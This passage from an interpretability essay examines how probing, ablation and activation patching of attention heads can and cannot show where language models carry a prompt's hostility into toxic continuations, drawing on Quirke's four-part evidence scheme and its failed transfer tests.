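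The early peaks fit speaker inference less well. An estimate of who is writing should draw on the whole prompt, so we would expect it to be clearest after several layers of attention have combined the words. But the probes predict a toxicity score, not a type of writer, so they could miss a representation of the writer that is strongest in a layer where the score is harder to predict.

Aligned probing doesn't test the feedback explanation, under which toxicity early in a continuation makes later toxicity more likely. It averages the hidden states over the whole continuation and gives the continuation one toxicity score, which discards the order needed to check this. A continuation that turns from calm to abusive can have much the same average and score as one that turns from abusive to calm.

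### Readable and necessary, but not proven

When probes can't separate the explanations, researchers usually turn to ablation. If an attention head's output at the word "neighbour" encodes the prompt's hostility, and ablating the head makes insults rarer, a researcher would naturally conclude that the head carries the hostility forward. Quirke's experiments on arithmetic and similar tasks test whether this kind of inference is reliable.

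Quirke treats four kinds of evidence as separate:

- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read the relevant information from the head's output.
- **Reversal:** restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the output into a different prompt changes the model's answer to match the prompt it came from.

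The paper lists eight heads or sets of heads that met the first three conditions, mostly in tasks other than the clock-time sums described earlier. None passed the transfer test. In one Llama case, restoring a head's output over the prompt repaired all the damage from ablating it, but moving that output into a prompt with a different task raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by only 0.001. In two of the tasks, patches changed the scores, but control patches changed them by similar amounts.

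A head that seems to carry hostility could fail in the same way, perhaps because it carries only the prompt's informal tone. Most work on toxic text has used only the first two kinds of evidence. Basile and colleagues, for example, chose heads whose outputs contained toxic words and then changed those outputs.

The heads may have carried something specific even though the transfers failed. Quirke ran the full test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method could also miss a real effect when the new prompt explicitly states a different task. In Qwen, adding a vector known to encode a comparison task raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison.

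The result of a toxicity test could depend on whether the model has been tuned. A base model given a calm prompt ending in "my neighbour is such a" has no instruction to be polite, so patching in a head's output that carries hostility might well transfer the hostility. A tuned model has learned to be polite, which may act like an opposing instruction. If the same patch failed in the tuned model, the head might carry no hostility, or the model's training might override it.
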